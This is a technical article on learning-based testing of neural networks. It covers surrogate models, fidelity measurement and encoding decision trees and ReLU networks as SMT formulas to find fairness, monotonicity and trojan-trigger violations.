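# Learning-based testing of neural networks with surrogate models and SMT solvers

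## Testing a system by learning a model of it

Learning-based testing is a family of software-testing methods in which a learning algorithm builds a simplified model of a system from its inputs and outputs, and the tester uses that model to choose what to try next. The idea dates from the early 1980s and was first applied to ordinary programs. Since the late 2010s, researchers have also applied it to machine-learned systems, including neural networks. In one version, they translate the simplified model into logic and give it to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula. They can then use calculation rather than chance to look for inputs on which the network misbehaves. Because the solver searches the simplified model rather than the network itself, the method is useful only if a model simple enough for the solver is still close enough to the network.

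### Properties in place of a specification

A tester of ordinary software compares what a program does with its specification. A neural network seldom has a specification that gives the right output for every input. A bank, for example, trains a network to grant loans because nobody has written down the right decision for every applicant, and the training data contain decisions only for some past applicants. The bank can still require that two applicants who differ only in sex get the same decision. A requirement of the form "if the inputs satisfy A, the outputs must satisfy B" is a *property*, and a tester can check it without knowing the right output for any input.

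Sharma, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *MLCheck*, define this kind of fairness for a model $M$ and a sensitive feature $s$ as follows, for any two inputs $x$ and $y$:

$$(x_s \neq y_s) \land (\forall i \neq s:\ x_i = y_i) \Rightarrow M(x) = M(y)$$

Only a pair of inputs can break this property, but a single input can break other properties. For example, a classifier breaks the rule that every dog is an animal if it labels an input "dog" but not "animal".

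A model can fit monotone training data perfectly and still not be monotone. In *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, Sharma and Wehrheim (2020) give a toy data set of five loan applicants in which a longer employment contract never goes with a smaller loan, and a decision tree (a model that asks a series of yes/no questions) that fits all five perfectly. For someone with an income of 30 (in thousands of dollars), no children and a contract of length 9, the tree predicts a high loan. For the same person with a contract of length 10, it predicts a medium loan.

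That is easy to spot by eye with three features and a small tree. But twenty features with ten possible values each make $10^{20}$ inputs, and fairness concerns pairs of them, so the tester cannot try them all. The tester also cannot always look inside the model. A company that rents access to a network may show customers only its outputs, and even a tester who has the weights may want a method that works equally well on a random forest. Unless stated otherwise, the *model under test* is therefore a black box, meaning that the tester sees only its inputs and outputs.

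### Searching by chance

The simplest way to look for a violation is to draw inputs at random, run the model under test on them and check the property each time. This works well when violations are common. But if only one pair of inputs in a million breaks the property, 100,000 random pairs have about a one-in-ten chance of including a violation.

Adaptive random testing is meant to spread the tests out. In *Uncertainty-Driven Black-Box Test Data Generation*, Walkinshaw and Fraser (2016) describe it as repeatedly drawing a batch of random inputs and running only the one least like those already run. Every new test makes the next choice slower, though, so when the system runs quickly, plain random testing can do better by running more tests. The approach also needs a measure of distance, which is not obvious when a test is a pair of inputs. Sharma and Wehrheim designed a measure that averages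 the distance between two pairs' midpoints and the difference in how far apart each pair's members are.

In property-based testing, the user states a property, and a tool generates inputs and checks whether the property holds for them. The user often also supplies generator functions that produce only inputs satisfying the "if" part of the property, which avoids wasted tests. In its basic form, though, the tool chooses each new input without using the earlier outputs, which can be very informative. In the loan example, an attentive tester who saw a high loan at contract length 8 and a medium one at 12 would know exactly where to look.

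### The loop

Learning-based testing puts the outputs to use. Walkinshaw and Fraser give a generic procedure that covers most of the family:

1. Start with some inputs, which may come from an existing test set or from random draws.
2. Run the system on them and record each input together with its output.
3. Infer a model from all the recorded pairs.
4. Use the model to pick new inputs.
5. Run the system on those, add the results to the record, and return to step 3 unless a stopping rule holds.

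The tester can stop after a fixed number of rounds or when the test set reaches a maximum size. A more ambitious rule is to stop when the inferred model no longer changes, or when it agrees closely enough with the system. The tester keeps the test set that was produced by learning the model.

This generic loop doesn't specify how to use the model to pick inputs. *Learning-Based Testing for Procedural and Reactive Systems* (Meinke, 2015) picks them using a property that the system should satisfy. In each round, a checking program looks for an input that breaks the property on the learned model, and the tester runs the real system on that input. If the real output also breaks the property, the tester has found a bug. Either way, the tester refines the model with the new input and output.

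The learned model is the *surrogate*, which some papers call the white-box model, the behavioural model or the inferred model. An input, or pair of inputs, that breaks the property on the surrogate is a *candidate* until someone tries it on the model under test. It is a *confirmed test* if it also breaks the property there, and a *spurious candidate* if it does not. A spurious candidate often marks a place where the surrogate is wrong and so makes a useful training example.

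### When a system has had enough tests

*Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning*, an experimental paper from 2025, traces the method to two old problems in testing, which are how to choose tests that are good at exposing faults and when to stop testing. The usual stopping rule for ordinary programs is code coverage, the share of the program's lines or branches that the tests have executed. In *Behaviourally Adequate Software Testing*, Fraser and Walkinshaw show that tests can cover every branch and still miss a fault. Their example program sorts people by body mass index, but a typing error ends the "normal" range at 21 instead of 25. Five tests, with indices of 17.5, 20.8, 26.2, 31.1 and 43.0, execute every branch and give correct outputs, yet the program labels anyone between 21 and 25 "overweight". Code coverage is even less meaningful for a neural network, because nearly every input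 runs through the same lines of code.

Weyuker (1983), in *Assessing Test Data Adequacy through Program Inference*, proposed a different yardstick: a test set is good enough if one could reconstruct the program from it. Bergadano and Gunetti, in *Testing by Means of Inductive Program Learning*, restate the definition. Let $P$ be the program, $S$ its specification and $P_I$ the program that a learning procedure infers from the tests' inputs and outputs. The test set is *inference adequate* if

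$$P_I \equiv P \equiv S,$$

where $\equiv$ means "gives the same output on every input". The five body-mass tests fail badly by this standard, because nobody could recover the formula or the category boundaries from them. Where no specification exists, only $P_I \equiv P$ remains, and this weaker condition means something less: the tests have captured everything the program does, right or wrong. A property has to supply the judgement.

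A year before Weyuker's paper, Timothy Budd and Dana Angluin examined two notions of correctness. The first compares a program with a known correct version. The second assumes only a set of alternative programs, at least one of which is correct, and a test set is then adequate if it distinguishes the program from every alternative that behaves differently. Rahman and Eisty (2025), in *Beyond Pass/Fail*, a review of the field, credit Budd and Angluin with the basic theory of learning-based testing, whereas Bergadano and Gunetti count the paper among those that treat the link between testing and learning only indirectly.

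Weyuker's criterion had serious practical problems. No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs are equivalent, and Aichernig, Mostowski and colleagues report in *Model Learning and Model-Based Testing* that Weyuker herself suggested approximating the comparison by further testing. Exact inference also tends to need an infeasible number of tests. Fraser and Walkinshaw therefore allow some error. They infer a model from one test set, measure its error rate on a second set drawn in the same way, and call the first set approximately adequate if the rate is below a chosen limit $\varepsilon$. They also warn that both sets may miss the few inputs that trigger some crucial behaviour. This is a serious limitation when searching for rare violations, because a surrogate can be accurate on nearly all inputs and still be wrong in the region where the violations occur.

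Zhu's theoretical work in *Software Testing as A Problem of Machine Learning* supports this, concluding that any function an algorithm can learn from examples can also be tested with a finite number of them. Zhu also concludes that the power of the learning algorithm determines which functions it can be used to test, so choosing a weak learner limits what can be tested.

### From numerical programs to learned models

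Bergadano and Gunetti believed their 1996 system was the first working test generator based on machine learning. The user describes a finite set of alternatives to the program under test. The system learns an alternative that agrees with the program on all tests so far, looks for an input on which the two differ, and adds that input to the tests. It repeats these steps until no alternatives are left. The tests serve only to distinguish the program from the alternatives, and the system does not check any property.

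Karl Meinke, a computer scientist at KTH in Stockholm, brought in properties and a solver in 2004, for programs that compute with real numbers. Meinke (2015), in *LBT for Procedural and Reactive Systems*, explains the construction. The surrogate is a patchwork of low-degree polynomials, each fitted to a cluster of neighbouring test results, and the patches shrink and fit better as results accumulate. The property has a precondition and a postcondition. For a program that computes square roots, the input must satisfy $x \geq 0$ and the output $y$ must satisfy $|y^2 - x| \leq \varepsilon$. To look for a bug, one replaces the unknown output by the polynomial $p(x)$ and asks for an $x$ within the patch that satisfies

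$$x \geq 0 \ \land\ |p(x)^2 - x| > \varepsilon .$$

The pattern, "precondition and not postcondition", has stayed the same since. Meinke reports a tenfold speed-up over random testing on a bubble-sort program. In practice, however, the solving algorithm could handle only six to eight variables, and a polynomial patch in $m$ variables of degree $d$ needs $(d+1)^m$ data points. With 20 inputs, even patches of degree one would need about a million points each.

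Later work mostly tested *reactive* systems, such as network protocols and car electronics, which respond to a stream of events. Rahman and Eisty narrowed 819 search results to 52 papers. Of these, 17 use automata (models made of states and the transitions between them) as surrogates, five use machine-learning models, four use genetic algorithms and two use polynomials. Almost all the industrial results come from work with automata. One study found 17 bugs in implementations of MQTT, a messaging protocol for connected devices. Another, on automotive control units, detected eight of ten planted errors. Rahman and Eisty take such results as a sign that the method as a whole has untapped potential. That seems optimistic for neural networks, because an automaton can exactly match a protocol with a few dozen states but not a loan classifier with continuous inputs.

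Fewer papers led to solver-based testing of learned models. In 2015 Papadopoulos and Walkinshaw learned decision trees from small numerical programs and used an SMT solver to find inputs that reach each branch of the tree, but they did not yet test for a property. In 2020 Sharma and Wehrheim tested black-box learned models for monotonicity by learning a decision tree as a surrogate and searching the tree with an SMT solver. A year later Sharma and colleagues extended this method to other properties and to neural networks as surrogates.

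### What an SMT solver does

SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories". The older satisfiability problem asks whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. An *SMT solver* handles formulas that also contain, as Hadzic (2019), in *Introduction to SMT with Z3*, lists them, integers, real numbers, arrays and the like. The guide *Getting Started with Z3 Python* introduces Z3, the solver that Sharma and Wehrheim use, with three conditions on two integers:

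$$x + y > 5, \qquad x > 1, \qquad y > 1 .$$

Z3 returns "satisfiable" and the values $x = 2$, $y = 4$. Many other values would also work, and the solver could return any of them. If we add the conditions $x < 3$ and $y < 3$, both numbers have to be 2, so their sum is 4 and Z3 returns "unsatisfiable". An "unsatisfiable" result proves that no solution exists, which random sampling cannot do.

For testing, the formula combines a description of the surrogate with the negation of the property, so any values that satisfy it are a candidate counterexample for the model under test. Given the loan tree, Z3 returned the two applicants described above, with contracts of length 9 and 10. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the surrogate has the property, but as Sharma and Wehrheim note, this doesn't prove that the model under test has it too.

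### Learnable and usable

Walkinshaw and Fraser observe that a learning algorithm must be able to infer the surrogate from the system's behaviour, and the tester must be able to derive new inputs from it. Using an SMT solver makes the second requirement stricter, because the surrogate must be *encodable*, meaning that one can translate it into a formula that the solver can handle in practical time. Small decision trees meet this requirement easily, but many of the models that learn best do not. According to Walkinshaw and Fraser, this had kept whole families of learning algorithms out of the field.

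*Fidelity* measures how well a surrogate meets the demand for learnability. It is the share of inputs on which the surrogate gives the same answer as the model under test, and it means little unless the reader knows which inputs were used. Solvers do not produce typical inputs, so agreement on typical inputs is weak evidence of agreement on the inputs a solver will produce.

### Two meanings of "invalid"

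The word "invalid" has two meanings in this literature. Sharma and colleagues call a counterexample invalid when it breaks the property on the surrogate but not on the model under test. One run of the model under test is enough to identify such a spurious candidate.

In its other meaning, the word describes the input itself. An *invalid test* is a test whose input could not occur in, or has no meaning for, the intended use. For example, an applicant aged 19 cannot have spent 25 years in the same job, but running the network does not reveal this, because the network returns an answer for any numbers of the right format. This impossible applicant may well break the property on the network and so count as a confirmed test, while a spurious candidate can describe an ordinary person.

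A sensible test can still be an *ineffective test*, which reveals no fault or only repeats one already found. For example, if fifty confirmed pairs of loan applicants all straddle the same boundary between contract lengths 9 and 10, the first pair reveals a fault and the other forty-nine are ineffective tests.

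## Learning the surrogate

Training a surrogate is ordinary supervised learning, except that each label is the output of the model under test, whether or not it is correct. Nobody has to judge whether an applicant deserved the loan, so labelling an input takes only one run of the model. Sharma and colleagues draw the inputs at random and use standard libraries to train either a decision tree or a small neural network on the labelled set. The tree is the default, but the user can choose either.

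### Fidelity and accuracy

A good surrogate copies the mistakes of the model under test along with everything else. Suppose a network decides on five loan applicants, and a tester has two surrogates of it:

| Applicant | Right decision | Network | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | grant | grant | grant | grant |
| 2 | grant | refuse | refuse | grant |
| 3 | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |
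| 4 | refuse | grant | grant | refuse |
| 5 | grant | grant | refuse | grant |

Surrogate A agrees with the network on four applicants, so its fidelity on this set is 80%, although it is right about only two of them. Surrogate B is right about all five, but its fidelity is only 60%. Suppose that applicants 1 and 2 differ only in sex. The network breaks the fairness property because it classifies them differently. A solver could find this pair on surrogate A, but not on surrogate B, which classifies both applicants the same way.

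Real networks with excellent test scores also make such mistakes. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) trained a recurrent network to recognise simple email addresses. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates an internal state after each. Theirs scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, yet it accepts "25.net", which has no @ sign. A surrogate that correctly rejected "25.net" would be less useful to a tester because it would not reproduce the network's mistake.

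### Measuring fidelity

For a surrogate $S$, a model under test $M$ and a distribution $D$ of inputs, fidelity is

$$\mathrm{fid}_D(S, M) = \Pr_{x \sim D}\,[\,S(x) = M(x)\,].$$

The tester estimates fidelity by drawing fresh inputs from $D$ and counting how often the surrogate and the network agree. The choice of $D$ can determine the result. If a network refuses 99% of random applicants, a surrogate that refuses everybody has 99% fidelity on them, but it is useless for testing fairness because it treats every pair of applicants alike.

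An estimate from a sample can be too high by luck. Mayr, Visca and Yovine (2020), in *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks*, use a standard result from learning theory to limit this risk. Suppose the surrogate and the model disagree on a share $\varepsilon$ of the inputs from $D$. The probability that $m$ independent draws all miss the disagreement is

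$$(1-\varepsilon)^m \leq e^{-\varepsilon m},$$

which is at most $\delta$ once $m \geq \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$. A tester who sees $m$ agreements and no disagreement can therefore claim, with confidence $1-\delta$, that the error rate is at most $\ln(1/\delta)/m$. For a network trained on balanced brackets, with $\delta = 0.005$, Mayr and colleagues got a bound of about 0.28% from some 1,900 agreements and one of 0.0026% from some 203,000. A hundred times more runs buys a bound a hundred times tighter, and disagreements on one input in a million would fit under either.

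The bound also holds only for inputs drawn from $D$. In another experiment, Mayr and colleagues trained a network on stretches of human DNA to recognise a TATA-box, a short run rich in the letters T and A. They used about 106,000 generated strings of 50 letters to check whether the network accepts only strings with such a run. They found no violation, which puts the violation rate below 0.01% for strings from that generator. Real human DNA makes up a tiny share of all possible 50-letter strings, so the result is weak evidence about how the network behaves on the DNA it was meant for.

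No such figures exist for the solver-based tools that test loan-type models. Sharma and colleagues do not report fidelity. Sharma and Wehrheim instead count how often they had to retrain the decision tree before it led to a confirmed test. The first tree was enough for 27 of their 90 models under test, and most of the other successful searches needed ten retrainings or fewer. A logistic regression model trained on Adult, a set of census records, needed 37. Sharma and Wehrheim conclude that the trees approximate the models well enough.

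The count is a poor substitute for measuring fidelity, though, because even a tree that approximates the model badly soon leads to a violation where violations are common, and because the count leaves out every model on which the search found nothing. These include nine models on which one of the random methods did find a violation. All nine came from two data sets, ERA and ESL, on which the models had low accuracy even on their own training data (below 62%, and below 30% for ERA). Sharma and Wehrheim suspect that the trees generalised differently from the models on these data sets. Measuring fidelity directly could have tested this explanation with little extra work.

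### Choosing the inputs to learn from

Uniform random inputs cover the whole input space thinly, including unusual regions that a solver may later search, but they contain few examples of rare behaviour. If a network grants a loan to one random applicant in a thousand, a sample of 1,000 will have about one grant, which is too few for any algorithm to learn the boundary between grants and refusals.

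Inputs from the model's own training data, by contrast, describe realistic people and usually include many examples of each answer, but they leave large regions of the input space empty. If the data contain no 20-year-olds with high incomes, the surrogate's answers for such people are guesses, but the solver can still choose such people as test inputs. A customer who rents the model also may not have its training data.

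Sharma and Wehrheim draw 90% of their inputs at random and 10% from the training data. They base this mix on a finding by Johansson and colleagues that random inputs gave the best approximations. Sharma and Wehrheim do not test other mixes, so their experiments don't show how much the mix matters.

The tester can also choose inputs that cover combinations of features. In pairwise coverage, each value of a feature occurs together with each value of every other feature in at least one input. Twenty features with ten values each form 190 pairs of features and 19,000 pairs of values. One input covers 190 of these, so the tester needs at least 100 inputs, and in practice a few hundred are enough. The sample can still miss a behaviour that depends on three features at once, and covering all triples takes at least 1,000 inputs. After a first round, the tester can look for combinations that seem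 to cause a particular answer and add more inputs that contain them.

### Piecewise polynomials

Meinke forms the polynomial patches for numerical programs as follows. Every tested input becomes the centre of a sphere that also contains its nearest neighbours, just enough of them to determine one polynomial. With two inputs and degree one, this takes four points, and the polynomial has the form

$$p(x, y) = a + bx + cy + dxy .$$

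The spheres overlap, which makes the combined model smoother. A jump in the program's output makes the model inaccurate only in the spheres that straddle it. Each polynomial is usable only inside its own sphere, because its values soon diverge towards infinity outside it.

Meinke searched these patches with *cylindrical algebraic decomposition*, a procedure that predates SMT solvers. It divides the space of the variables into finitely many cells within which no polynomial in the formula changes sign, so checking one point per cell is enough to decide whether the formula can be satisfied. The answer is always exact, but the running time grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables, which explains the practical limit of six to eight. For programs with more inputs, Meinke proposes varying only a few at a time. In *A Learning-based Approach to Unit Testing of Numerical Software*, Meinke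 and Niu (2010) used the same kind of surrogate to look for errors they had injected into numerical programs.

Meinke measures convergence instead of fidelity. When a new test changes a sphere, the method estimates the integrals of the old and new polynomials over the new sphere, and their difference shows how much the surrogate is still changing there. The next test goes to the sphere that has converged least. A small difference does not prove a good fit, because two quite different polynomials can have the same integral, and the surrogate also stops changing in a sphere if new tests keep missing the faulty region.

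Polynomials suit smooth functions of a few real variables, but they fit classifiers poorly because a classifier's output stays constant over a large region and then changes abruptly.

### Decision trees

A decision tree divides the input space into boxes and gives a single answer in each, which fits a classifier much better. The training algorithm starts with all samples in one group, tries splits such as "income below 30", keeps the one that best separates the answers, and repeats the procedure on each part. Papadopoulos and Walkinshaw trained their trees with J48, a Java version of the widely used C4.5 algorithm. It scores splits by *entropy*,

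$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c ,$$

where $p_c$ is the share of samples in a group with answer $c$. A group of half grants and half refusals has an entropy of 1, and a group with only one answer has an entropy of 0. The algorithm prefers splits that lower the entropy most, with a correction that stops it from favouring splits into many tiny groups.

Each path through the tree is a list of simple comparisons, which SMT solvers handle easily. Papadopoulos and Walkinshaw used the solver Z3. The size of the tree is rarely a problem. Sharma and Wehrheim trained a tree on each of their ten data sets to indicate how large their surrogates get, and the trees had between 11 and 4,673 nodes.

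The weakness of trees is that each split tests only one feature, so all the boundaries run parallel to the axes. Suppose a network grants a loan whenever income exceeds debt, with both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The true boundary is a diagonal line, which the tree can only approximate with a staircase. With $n$ equal steps, the best staircase disagrees with the network on a share $1/(4n)$ of the unit square. Five steps therefore give a fidelity of 95% on uniform inputs, and 25 steps give 99%. This works well enough for two features, but a boundary that depends on twenty features at once needs far more boxes, and the tester needs samples to place each one.

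### Small ReLU networks

A ReLU network can represent the diagonal exactly. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs zero unless the sum is positive, in which case the output rises linearly with the sum, so the unit's boundary can run at any angle. The network's output is a surface of flat pieces joined at their edges, and training adjusts all the pieces together.

This flexibility makes solving harder. Each unit is either on or off, so a network with two hidden layers of ten units each, the default in Sharma and colleagues' tool, has up to $2^{20}$ (about a million) on/off combinations. To keep the arithmetic manageable, they train the network so that every weight lies between −10 and 10 and has only three decimal places.

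The surrogate can still be much smaller than the network under test. Sharma and colleagues tested some networks with one hidden layer of 100 units and others with two layers of 64. They argue that the depth of the model under test does not limit the method, because the solver is run only on the small surrogate. This is true of the solver's running time, but a deeper model may well have behaviour that twenty units cannot copy. For image classifiers with 100 pixels, they write that the small network approximates the model "much better" than a tree. They infer this from the number of violations found with each surrogate, not from a measurement of its agreement with the model.

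### Automata for recurrent networks

The surrogates described so far take a fixed number of inputs. A recurrent network takes sequences of any length, so no formula with a fixed list of input variables covers all of its behaviour. The usual surrogate for it is a *finite automaton*, which has a finite set of states, moves between them as it reads each symbol, and accepts a sequence if the last state it reaches is an accepting state.

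Most of this work uses L\*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L\* relies on two kinds of query. The first checks whether the network accepts a given sequence, which takes a single run. The second checks whether the current automaton agrees with the network on every sequence and, if not, finds a sequence on which they differ. Nobody can answer the second query exactly for a realistic network, so the methods differ mainly in how they search for a disagreement.

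Weiss and colleagues group the network's internal states into a small number of clusters and treat the result as a second, rougher automaton. Wherever it disagrees with the one from L\*, at least one of the two must be wrong, and running the network shows which. The method thus needs access to the network's internals. They compared it with a random search on two networks trained to accept strings of letters and brackets in which the brackets balance. Each extraction had 400 seconds, and fidelity is the agreement with the network on its training strings:

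| Network | Fidelity, cluster search | Fidelity, random search | Nesting depth learned, cluster search | Nesting depth learned, random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 99.98% | 87.12% | 8 | 2 |
| LSTM | 99.98% | 94.19% | 8 | 3 |

GRU and LSTM are two common recurrent network designs. Both searches used the same learning algorithm and networks, so the gap between their results comes entirely from how each search looked for disagreements between the automaton and the network. Random strings almost never have balanced brackets, so an automaton that handles only shallow nesting agrees with the network on nearly all of them, and random search is unlikely to expose the automaton's error.

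The method failed on the email network. After 178 seconds, L\* proposed an automaton with 134 states that agreed with the network on the training strings at a rate close to chance. Weiss and colleagues suspect that the network had learned something too complicated for any small automaton to represent.

Other researchers search for disagreements without looking inside the network. *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues, 2022) uses the current automaton to plan the test sequences. Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig won a competition with this method, as they report in *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers* (2023). On three networks that no finite automaton can match exactly, their automata had error rates of 0.007% to 0.014%. On a fourth network, an automaton with 200 states had an error rate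 of 0.12%, and one with 7,708 states still had 0.075%. On a fifth, they found no usable structure, and running the learning for longer brought no improvement.

In their most instructive case, an 18-state automaton had an error rate of 0.0002% on the competition's hidden test sequences, but a more thorough search found many sequences on which it and the network disagreed. So a solver can still find many disagreements even when the fidelity score is nearly perfect.

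A tester can check a property on an automaton without an SMT solver by building a second automaton that accepts exactly the forbidden sequences, running the two in step, and looking for a path that ends in an accepting state of both. Model checkers routinely do this kind of search through a finite graph. *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models* combines such a check with the learning, so that the property guides which parts of the surrogate get refined.

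Mayr and colleagues use L\* to learn only the set of sequences that the network accepts and the property forbids, rather than a surrogate of the whole network. If the learned set is not empty, L\* has already found a real violation on the network, so no separate check is needed.

They compared the two approaches on a network trained on the behaviour of a car's cruise controller, checking the property that no braking event occurs before the first acceleration event. At the two looser settings, seven attempts to learn the whole network finished in time. All seven automata exceeded the size limit, with average error bounds of 3% to 5%, and five of them violated the property. Among two million generated sequences, none violated the property on both an automaton and the network. Learning the violations directly found none, with a bound of about 0.007% at the strictest setting. The violations on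 the five automata were most likely errors of the surrogates.

### Local surrogates

All of these surrogates are *global*, meaning that each one imitates the model under test across all inputs. A *local* surrogate imitates it only near one input. A very simple model can be faithful there, because even a strongly curved decision boundary is almost straight close up.

LIME, a tool for explaining individual predictions, makes many slightly changed copies of one input, runs the model on them, and fits a simple model to the outputs, giving the closest copies the most weight. *Black Box Fairness Testing of Machine Learning Models* (Aggarwal, Lohia and colleagues, 2019) uses LIME to test fairness. According to Sharma and colleagues, the method uses LIME to obtain a single path of a decision tree, then generates tests by *dynamic symbolic execution*, a technique from ordinary software testing that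 changes the conditions along a path one at a time.

Suppose the path for one applicant predicts a high loan when income is at least 30 and the contract is below 10. The tester keeps the first condition, reverses the second, and asks the solver for an applicant with an income of at least 30 and a contract of at least 10. The tester then runs the model under test on this applicant and on a copy with the other sex. If the decisions match, the tester can start another local path from the new applicant.

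The solver has much less to check on a short path than in a whole tree. On some tasks, Aggarwal and colleagues' method ran faster than the global surrogates of Sharma and colleagues, who attribute both its speed and the smaller number of violations it found to its considering only some paths. However, the method needs new samples for each starting input, because a surrogate fitted around one applicant can't be relied on for a very different one. Sharma and colleagues give no fidelity figure for the local paths. If the solver finds no violation on a global tree, the whole tree has the property, but if it finds none along one local path, the other paths are still unchecked.

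## Turning the surrogate and the property into a formula

An SMT solver accepts only formulas, so the tester first has to write the surrogate's splits or weights as constraints on variables and then add the property. The surrogate's constraints should leave the inputs free but fix everything computed from them.

### Encoding a decision tree

Suppose a small tree decides on loans from two features, income (in thousands of dollars) and group (0 or 1). It refuses everyone with an income below 30 and members of group 1 with an income below 40. Everyone else gets the loan.

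| Node | Parent | Condition on the edge | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (root) | | | |
| 1 | 0 | income < 30 | refuse |
| 2 | 0 | income ≥ 30 | |
| 3 | 2 | group = 0 | grant |
| 4 | 2 | group = 1 | |
| 5 | 4 | income < 40 | refuse |
| 6 | 4 | income ≥ 40 | grant |

Sharma and colleagues give each node a truth variable, which is true when the input passes through that node. The root's variable $s_0$ is always true. Every other node $j$, with parent $p$ and edge condition $c_j$, gets the constraint

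$$s_j \Leftrightarrow (s_p \land c_j),$$

and each leaf also sets the class:

$$s_j \Rightarrow (\mathit{class} = \text{answer of leaf } j).$$

Node 5, for example, gives $s_5 \Leftrightarrow (s_4 \land \mathit{income} < 40)$ and $s_5 \Rightarrow (\mathit{class} = \text{refuse})$. The first formula needs the double arrow because, if it pointed only from left to right, the solver could set every leaf's variable to false. This would leave the class free, and the solver would return violations that the tree does not have.

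The condition "$s_j \Rightarrow$" matters just as much, but Sharma and colleagues omit it from their printed leaf constraint. As printed, the constraint requires the class to be both "refuse" and "grant", so no input could satisfy it. The mistake is presumably only in the paper, since the tool does find violations.

Sharma and Wehrheim use a simpler layout with one implication per path and no node variables. For the loan tree with contract lengths described earlier, one of the four implications is

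$$(\mathit{contract} < 10 \land \mathit{income} \geq 30) \Rightarrow \mathit{class} = 2 .$$

The classes are numbered 0 for no loan, 1 for medium and 2 for high, so the solver can compare two loans with "≤". The path layout and the node layout have the same solutions, but the path layout repeats conditions. A full tree ten levels deep has 1,024 leaves, so its paths contain 10,240 conditions, whereas the node layout needs one for each of the tree's 2,046 edges.

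Sharma and Wehrheim's formula has no variable for the number of children, because the tree never splits on it. The solver therefore returns no value for it, and the tester has to choose one before running the model under test. If two applicants should differ only in contract length, the tester must give both the same number of children.

### Encoding a ReLU network

A network needs two number variables per hidden unit, one for the weighted sum that enters it and one for what comes out. For unit $l$ in layer $i$, with weights $w$ and bias $b$, Sharma and colleagues write

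$$\mathit{in}_l^{(i)} = \sum_j w_{jl}^{(i-1)}\, \mathit{out}_j^{(i-1)} + b_l^{(i)},$$

$$\bigl(\mathit{in}_l^{(i)} < 0 \land \mathit{out}_l^{(i)} = 0\bigr) \lor \bigl(\mathit{in}_l^{(i)} \geq 0 \land \mathit{out}_l^{(i)} = \mathit{in}_l^{(i)}\bigr).$$

The first line is linear algebra. The second expresses the ReLU as a choice between "off" and "on". Output units have no ReLU, so they need only the first line.

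As an example, take a network with one input $x$ and two hidden units:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 4), \qquad \mathit{score} = h_1 - 2h_2 .$$

The surrogate accepts an applicant if the score is at least 2. The formula consists of $\mathit{in}_1 = x$, $\mathit{in}_2 = x - 4$, the two-case constraint for each unit, and $\mathit{score} = \mathit{out}_1 - 2\,\mathit{out}_2$.

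Most classifiers have one output per class and predict the class with the largest output. Sharma and colleagues encode this rule by requiring the predicted class's output to be at least as large as every other. They ignore ties "for simplicity", but if "grant" and "refuse" both score 0.5, both satisfy the rule. When the formula describes two applicants, the solver could then pick "grant" for one and "refuse" for the other, even though the surrogate gives both applicants the same scores.

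Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*, avoid this by letting the first of the tied classes win. With outputs $y_1, \dots, y_m$, the class is $i$ exactly when

$$\bigwedge_{j<i} (y_i > y_j) \ \land\ \bigwedge_{j>i} (y_i \geq y_j).$$

A classifier that can give several labels at once, such as "dog" and "animal", needs a different rule. Sharma and colleagues compare each label's output with a learned threshold, much as the example network compares its score with 2.

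The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) shows that the encoding is exact, meaning that every run of the network corresponds to a solution of the formula and every solution to a run. The formula's length grows in proportion to the number of units and connections. Albarghouthi traces the idea of encoding networks as constraints to a 2010 paper by Pulina and Tacchella. The basic scheme has changed little since then. For example, *MUC-G4* (2025), a method for re-checking networks after compression, still uses an input variable and an output variable for each unit.

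### From "A implies B" to "A and not B"

An implication fails in only one way, which is that its first part is true and its second part is false. To look for a violation of "if $A$ then $B$", the tester therefore joins three things, where $F_S$ is the surrogate's formula:

$$F_S \land A \land \neg B .$$

This formula has a solution exactly when the surrogate violates the property on some input. If there is such an input, we get a solution by setting the input variables to its values and all other variables to the values the surrogate computes from them. This assignment satisfies $F_S$ because the values come from a real run of the surrogate, and it satisfies $A$ and $\neg B$ because the input is a violation. Conversely, in any solution, $F_S$ forces the class variable to equal the class that the surrogate assigns to the chosen input. Since $A$ and $\neg B$ also hold, the surrogate violates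 the property on that input.

For the rule that every dog is an animal, $A$ is empty, and the tester adds only "dog is true and animal is false". Sharma and colleagues also test image classifiers for *trojans*, which are small pixel patterns that make a network give the answer the attacker chose. The property is "if the trigger pixels have these values, the answer is the digit 4". The formula fixes the trigger pixels, leaves the others free, and requires an answer other than 4. A solution is an image on which the attack fails.

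Users of MLCheck, the tool that Sharma and colleagues built, write a short Python program instead of writing these formulas by hand. The program calls the function Assume for each condition on the inputs and Assert for the condition on the outputs. Running it produces one piece of formula per call, and the tool negates the assertion and joins everything together. A loop can therefore produce a condition for each of fifty features in a few lines of code.

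### Properties that compare two inputs

Fairness needs one more step. A single copy of the surrogate's formula has one variable for each feature and one for the class. "The two applicants get different answers" would become $\mathit{class} \neq \mathit{class}$, which nothing satisfies. The tester therefore writes the surrogate's formula twice, with the same splits or weights but separate variables, and uses the property to link the copies. For four features $a, b, c, d$ with $b$ as the sensitive one, Sharma and colleagues add

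$$a_1 = a_2 \ \land\ b_1 \neq b_2 \ \land\ c_1 = c_2 \ \land\ d_1 = d_2 \ \land\ \mathit{class}_1 \neq \mathit{class}_2 .$$

A property that relates several runs of the same system is a *hyperproperty*. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) calls the doubling trick by its standard name, *self-composition*, and *CertiFair* (2022) calls the doubled network a *product network*. A pair of inputs to the original network is a single input to the doubled one, so any method that can check properties of one run can now check fairness.

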